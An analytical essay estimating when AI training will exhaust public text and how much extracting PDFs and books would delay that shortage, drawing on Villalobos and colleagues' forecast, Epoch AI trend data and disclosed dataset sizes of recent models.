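Villalobos and colleagues forecast demand in two ways. The simpler one extends a line fitted to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Those sizes grew about 2.4 times a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3. The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At 2.4 times a year, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years.

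The second forecast starts from computing power. A training run takes about 6ND operations, and a compute-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 tokens, so N = D/20. Substituting this gives C = 6D²/20, or

D = √(20/6 × C)

For a run of C = 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 20/6 × C is about 1.7 × 10²⁹. The square root of that is about 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or roughly 400 trillion tokens. This forecast follows the historical trend until around 2030, then slows because chips, electricity and budgets limit how fast compute can grow. Villalobos and colleagues give the two forecasts equal weight.

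"Will We Run Out of Data?" projects that training runs will use the whole stock of public text between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028. Overtraining by a factor of five uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute, which brings the date forward by about a year. Overtraining by a factor of 100 uses ten times as much text and would have exhausted the stock by 2025.

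Compute has grown about as fast as the forecast requires. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, a run a hundred times larger, at 5 × 10²⁸ operations, would come 2.9 years after Grok 4's July 2025 release, in the middle of 2028.

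The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is out of date for many new models, however, because many developers now build mixtures of experts, for which the best ratio is higher. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes one with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for any one token. Microsoft AI puts the compute-optimal range for this design at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, so what Villalobos and colleagues call overtraining by a factor of five or ten is normal for a mixture of experts. At 100 or 200 tokens per active parameter, a stock of 400 trillion tokens supports a run of only 10²⁸ or 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the shortage arrives 12 to 17 months sooner than at 20. This correction is larger than most plausible estimates of what documents would add.

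### How long documents would postpone the date

Suppose that developers have W tokens of good web text and that their demand grows by a factor of g each year. Documents add L tokens, each worth w web tokens, so the supply rises from W to W + wL. Demand needs some extra time to grow by the same proportion, and that time, in years, is the delay:

delay = ln(1 + wL/W) / ln g

With 100 trillion tokens of web text, 25 trillion tokens of documents and w = 1, the supply grows by a quarter. The delay is ln 1.25 / ln 2.4 = 0.223 / 0.875, or about a quarter of a year.

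The table gives other cases. The last column uses Epoch AI's newest estimate, from its tracker of dataset sizes, that language modelling datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year.

| Documents (L) | Good web text (W) | Worth of a document token (w) | Delay at 2.4 times a year | Delay at 3.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 trillion | 160 trillion | 1 | 2.0 months | 1.3 months |
| 25 trillion | 60 trillion | 1 | 4.8 months | 3.2 months |
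| 25 trillion | 100 trillion | 2 | 5.6 months | 3.7 months |
| 25 trillion | 100 trillion | 10 | 17 months | 11 months |
| 10 trillion | 100 trillion | 2 | 2.5 months | 1.7 months |

The last row is closest to the claim about extraction because it counts only the 10 trillion tokens in web PDFs and academic papers for which file format is plausibly the main obstacle. Even if each of those tokens is as useful as two web tokens, perfect extraction software would add less than three months to the forecast.

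With 25 trillion tokens of documents and 100 trillion of web text, a document token would have to be worth 5.6 web tokens for documents to add a full year at the lower growth rate, and almost 11 at the higher rate. Such values may be possible for specialised knowledge, but nobody has measured anything close to them on general tests.

The lower rate is probably the better guide to the next few years. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, datasets can grow 3.7 times a year only if compute grows almost 14 times a year, far above the fivefold growth that Epoch AI observes. At that ratio, fivefold growth in compute lets datasets grow about 2.2 times a year. The higher rate could continue only if developers kept raising tokens per parameter, as they have in recent years.

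The formula relies on several assumptions that favor documents. It assumes that developers get all the text at once, although most of it is in books that someone would have to buy and scan. It counts none of the documents as already in use, but Google probably has millions of those books. It also gives every document token the same value, though the first few trillion would probably help more than the last.

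Two other assumptions matter less. Developers can train repeatedly on documents as well as on web pages, so the allowance for repetition appears in both W and L and cancels out. The formula also ignores growth in the web. If the web's text grows by 5% a year, demand catches up with it more slowly, and every delay at the lower rate becomes about 6% longer.

Villalobos and colleagues expect that using private text, meaning all the world's private messages and social media posts, would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. Private text would roughly triple their upper estimate of the raw stock, and by the formula, tripling the supply delays a shortage by 15 months at growth of 2.4 times a year. Documents would therefore have to be worth about ten times as much per token as good web text to delay a shortage by as long as private text would.

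Microsoft AI's collection allows a check that doesn't depend on estimates of the whole web. After deduplication, the company had 18.7 trillion tokens of general, multilingual, scientific and mathematical text, presumably mostly from web pages, and 3.3 trillion tokens from PDFs, books and journals. With w = 1, these documents would cover about two months of growth in demand. Some of the scientific and mathematical text also came from PDFs, but even if all of it did, the documents would cover only about four months.

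### Why the first forecast came too early

The 2022 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues gave 2024 as the median date for using up high-quality text, and their 2024 revision moved it to 2028. Counting carefully filtered web pages as high-quality text raised their estimate of the stock fivefold, and allowing for training on the same text more than once added another factor of two to five.

Together these changes raised the estimated stock from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. Demand grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, so it takes almost four more years to reach a stock thirty times larger, which explains the whole change in the forecast date.

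The forecast of demand was more accurate. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so developers passed the old estimate of the high-quality stock in about the year that the 2022 paper gave. Passing it turned out not to matter much, because there was more good text than the paper had estimated. The extra text came from ordinary web pages, so a prediction in 2022 that developers would soon depend on books and papers would have been wrong. This is a reason to be careful with the 2028 forecast too.

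Press coverage made the revised forecast sound more alarming than it was. Fortune (2024) warned of an AI "bottleneck" and quoted Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the paper, comparing the use of text to a "literal gold rush". The paper predicts that developers will get past the shortage with synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training. It cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, although nobody knows how much of this comes from using data more efficiently.

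A developer can also keep improving models with a fixed amount of text by making them bigger. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute under ordinary scaling before reaching a plateau. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a similar result. With α and β both at 0.35, ordinary scaling would need about 50 times as much compute to match unlimited growth in model size. Progress can therefore continue after text runs out, but further gains start to require more compute.

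### Training runs since the forecast

The table compares some disclosed training dataset sizes with a curve that starts at 10 trillion tokens in June 2024, when the forecast came out, and grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's tracker.

| Model | Date | Disclosed tokens | Projected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 21 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 22 trillion |
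| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 trillion | 26 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 28 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 30 trillion | 57 trillion |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 45 trillion | 63 trillion |

The largest disclosed datasets were bigger than projected in early 2025 but smaller than projected by mid-2026. From Llama 3 to Qwen3, the maximum size grew by a factor of 2.4 in a year, exactly the projected rate. Over the next 15 months, from Qwen3 to Thinking Machines' Inkling, it grew by a factor of only 1.25. The growth in text was smaller still, because Thinking Machines says Inkling's 45 trillion tokens include images, audio and video.

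This is weak evidence of a shortage, because the companies with the most capable models rarely disclose their datasets. Thinking Machines says that Inkling is not the strongest model available. For the largest runs, one can only estimate the token count from compute. If all of Grok 4's training compute had gone into pretraining, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would imply about 41 trillion tokens. The ratios that Microsoft AI uses for a mixture of experts would imply 91 to 129 trillion. The true figure could be well above the curve or close to it.

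Epoch AI's tracker also requires careful reading. It lists the model DBRX at 9 trillion, whereas Villalobos and colleagues give 12 trillion tokens, so some of its entries seem to be in words. It gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a dataset of 150 trillion, more than six times its figure for a smaller model OpenAI released the same day. That number is probably an estimate based on compute, and is not proof that someone has already trained on half of the effective stock.

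MAI-Thinking-1 is more informative because Microsoft AI published both how much text it had and how much it used. The company trained the model without any text written by language models, so it was more likely than most developers to run short.

| Source | Unique tokens | Tokens used | Average uses per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 2.17 |
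| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 1.65 |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.53 |
| Other web text | 8.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 0.06 |

The company left almost half of its general PDFs and web pages unused, so more of either would have made little difference to this run, however well it was extracted. It also used the average PDF token about as often as the average web token, which fits the estimate that the two are worth roughly the same.

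The table does show a shortage of mathematical text. Microsoft AI repeated its mathematical text more than five times on average and capped repeats at eight for any dataset. Scientific PDFs went into the subject categories, so the PDFs it left unused were the less technical ones. Another 0.3 trillion tokens of good mathematical text would double the supply. That would cover more than nine months of growth at 2.4 times a year, but it would add only 1% to the whole collection. A forecast for all text together can therefore hide a shortage in a field where documents would help.

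An earlier experiment by the company suggests why variety matters in such fields. It trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, one with extra scientific text and one with extra code. The model with extra scientific text was better at predicting unseen scientific text early on, but the one with extra code overtook it about halfway through training. The company traced this to two scientific sources that made up 11.8% of the first model's data. The sources were high-quality but repetitive, and Microsoft AI suspects that a larger model learns less from them. New technical documents might help, but only if they covered material that isn't already on the web.

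### Whether a shortage shows in capabilities

AI progress hasn't slowed on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. One might expect a slowdown if a lack of text were already holding AI back. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*, a rise of about 16 points a year. That is within the range of 13 to 18 points a year that Longterm Wiki copies from Epoch AI's trends page. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before.

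This rules out a data limit that has stopped progress overall, but not a limit on pretraining, because developers have found other ways to improve their models. The index would look the same if pretraining had stalled and reinforcement learning had made up for it.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop in the series. Someone who expected a data limit could easily have read this as the first sign of one.

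Epoch AI explains it differently. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the stages that follow it. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more productive and cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In Epoch AI's example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, and post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more compute for experiments than OpenAI had.

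The data discussed in this account is mostly tasks for post-training. Good tasks take time to design and collect, and OpenAI may not have had enough of them. Epoch AI mentions a shortage of pretraining text only as something that might limit later models.

A calculation supports this reading. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining if it had followed the pattern of earlier versions. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would have taken 58 trillion tokens, a manageable two passes or so over a collection the size of Microsoft AI's. A mixture-of-experts model would have needed 129 to 183 trillion tokens, which is harder, so text could have been a secondary consideration.

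The best test for a pretraining limit is whether larger runs still bring the expected gains. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its scores were at or above the level this trend predicts. If a lack of text had already weakened the returns to scale, its scores should have been lower than predicted. But this is only one model, and benchmark scores may respond to changes in the data as well as to compute.

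Microsoft AI's results also suggest that a developer can keep improving a base model without training it on more text. MAI-Thinking-1's base model and an earlier one were both trained on 30 trillion tokens, but the newer model had about 1.5 times as many active parameters and a better training recipe. It predicted unseen text in code, science, mathematics and general questions 2 to 4% better. These gains are modest, and Microsoft AI doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of better data selection.

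If laboratories keep devoting a growing share of their compute to reinforcement learning, demand for text will grow more slowly than total compute, and the stock of text will last beyond 2028. GPT-5, for example, presumably needed less text than a model ten times its size would have. Epoch AI expects this shift to be temporary, because post-training has grown so fast that it will soon take up a large share of the compute budget, and after that laboratories can expand it only as fast as the budget grows. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

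### What forecasters expect to run out first

Some forecasters still expect data to be the main limit. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, argues that AI has entered a "data-limited regime", with about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text, too little new writing to keep up with demand, and a shrinking supply of hard tasks for reinforcement learning. The essay predicts that laboratories will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, compared with the roughly $7 billion a year they now pay outside suppliers.

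The essay's argument concerns coverage more than quantity. It claims that models are weakest in fields with little material on the web, and that with equally good data they would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming. This is plausible, but programming also has the advantage that a computer can check the answers.

Better PDF software would supply little of the missing information discussed in the essay, much of which is in companies' private files or has never been written down. Laboratories would have to license it or pay experts to produce it. Scanning is still useful, and the essay mentions Anthropic's purchase of printed books. Willison (2026) describes a more recent example, in which the news site 404 Media hid a tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books and followed it to an Amazon site in Las Vegas where workers cut up and scan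 books.

Present spending doesn't suggest that data is the tightest limit. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI alone would spend about $9 billion on computing for research in 2025, more than the essay's estimate of $7 billion for what the whole industry pays its data suppliers each year. The two figures may cover different years, and the $7 billion leaves out what laboratories spend on their own data teams. If the essay is right about 2030, the gap should narrow sharply over the next few years, so its prediction is fairly easy to check.

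Others expect money and electricity to slow pretraining first. The essay *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* forecasts that compute will keep growing fairly quickly until 2029 to 2031, when a company might train models on systems that draw 5 gigawatts and cost at least $50 billion a year. After that, it forecasts that companies will be unable to increase their budgets nearly as fast, so pretraining compute would grow little faster than chip performance per dollar.

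Training time could limit scaling even sooner. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because better chips and methods arrive before they finish. It expects runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute, so once runs stop getting longer, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the present rate.

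If compute grew more slowly, documents would delay a text shortage for longer. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.35 a year. If compute grew only that fast, demand for text would grow by a factor of about 1.16 a year. At w = 1 and with 100 trillion tokens of web text, the 25 trillion tokens of documents would then delay a shortage by almost 18 months instead of three.

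But models would also improve less in each of those extra months. Adding a quarter to the supply of text supports a compute-optimal run with about 1.56 times as much compute, whether developers take three months or 18 to get there. The gain is real but small in a field that has been increasing its compute fivefold every year.
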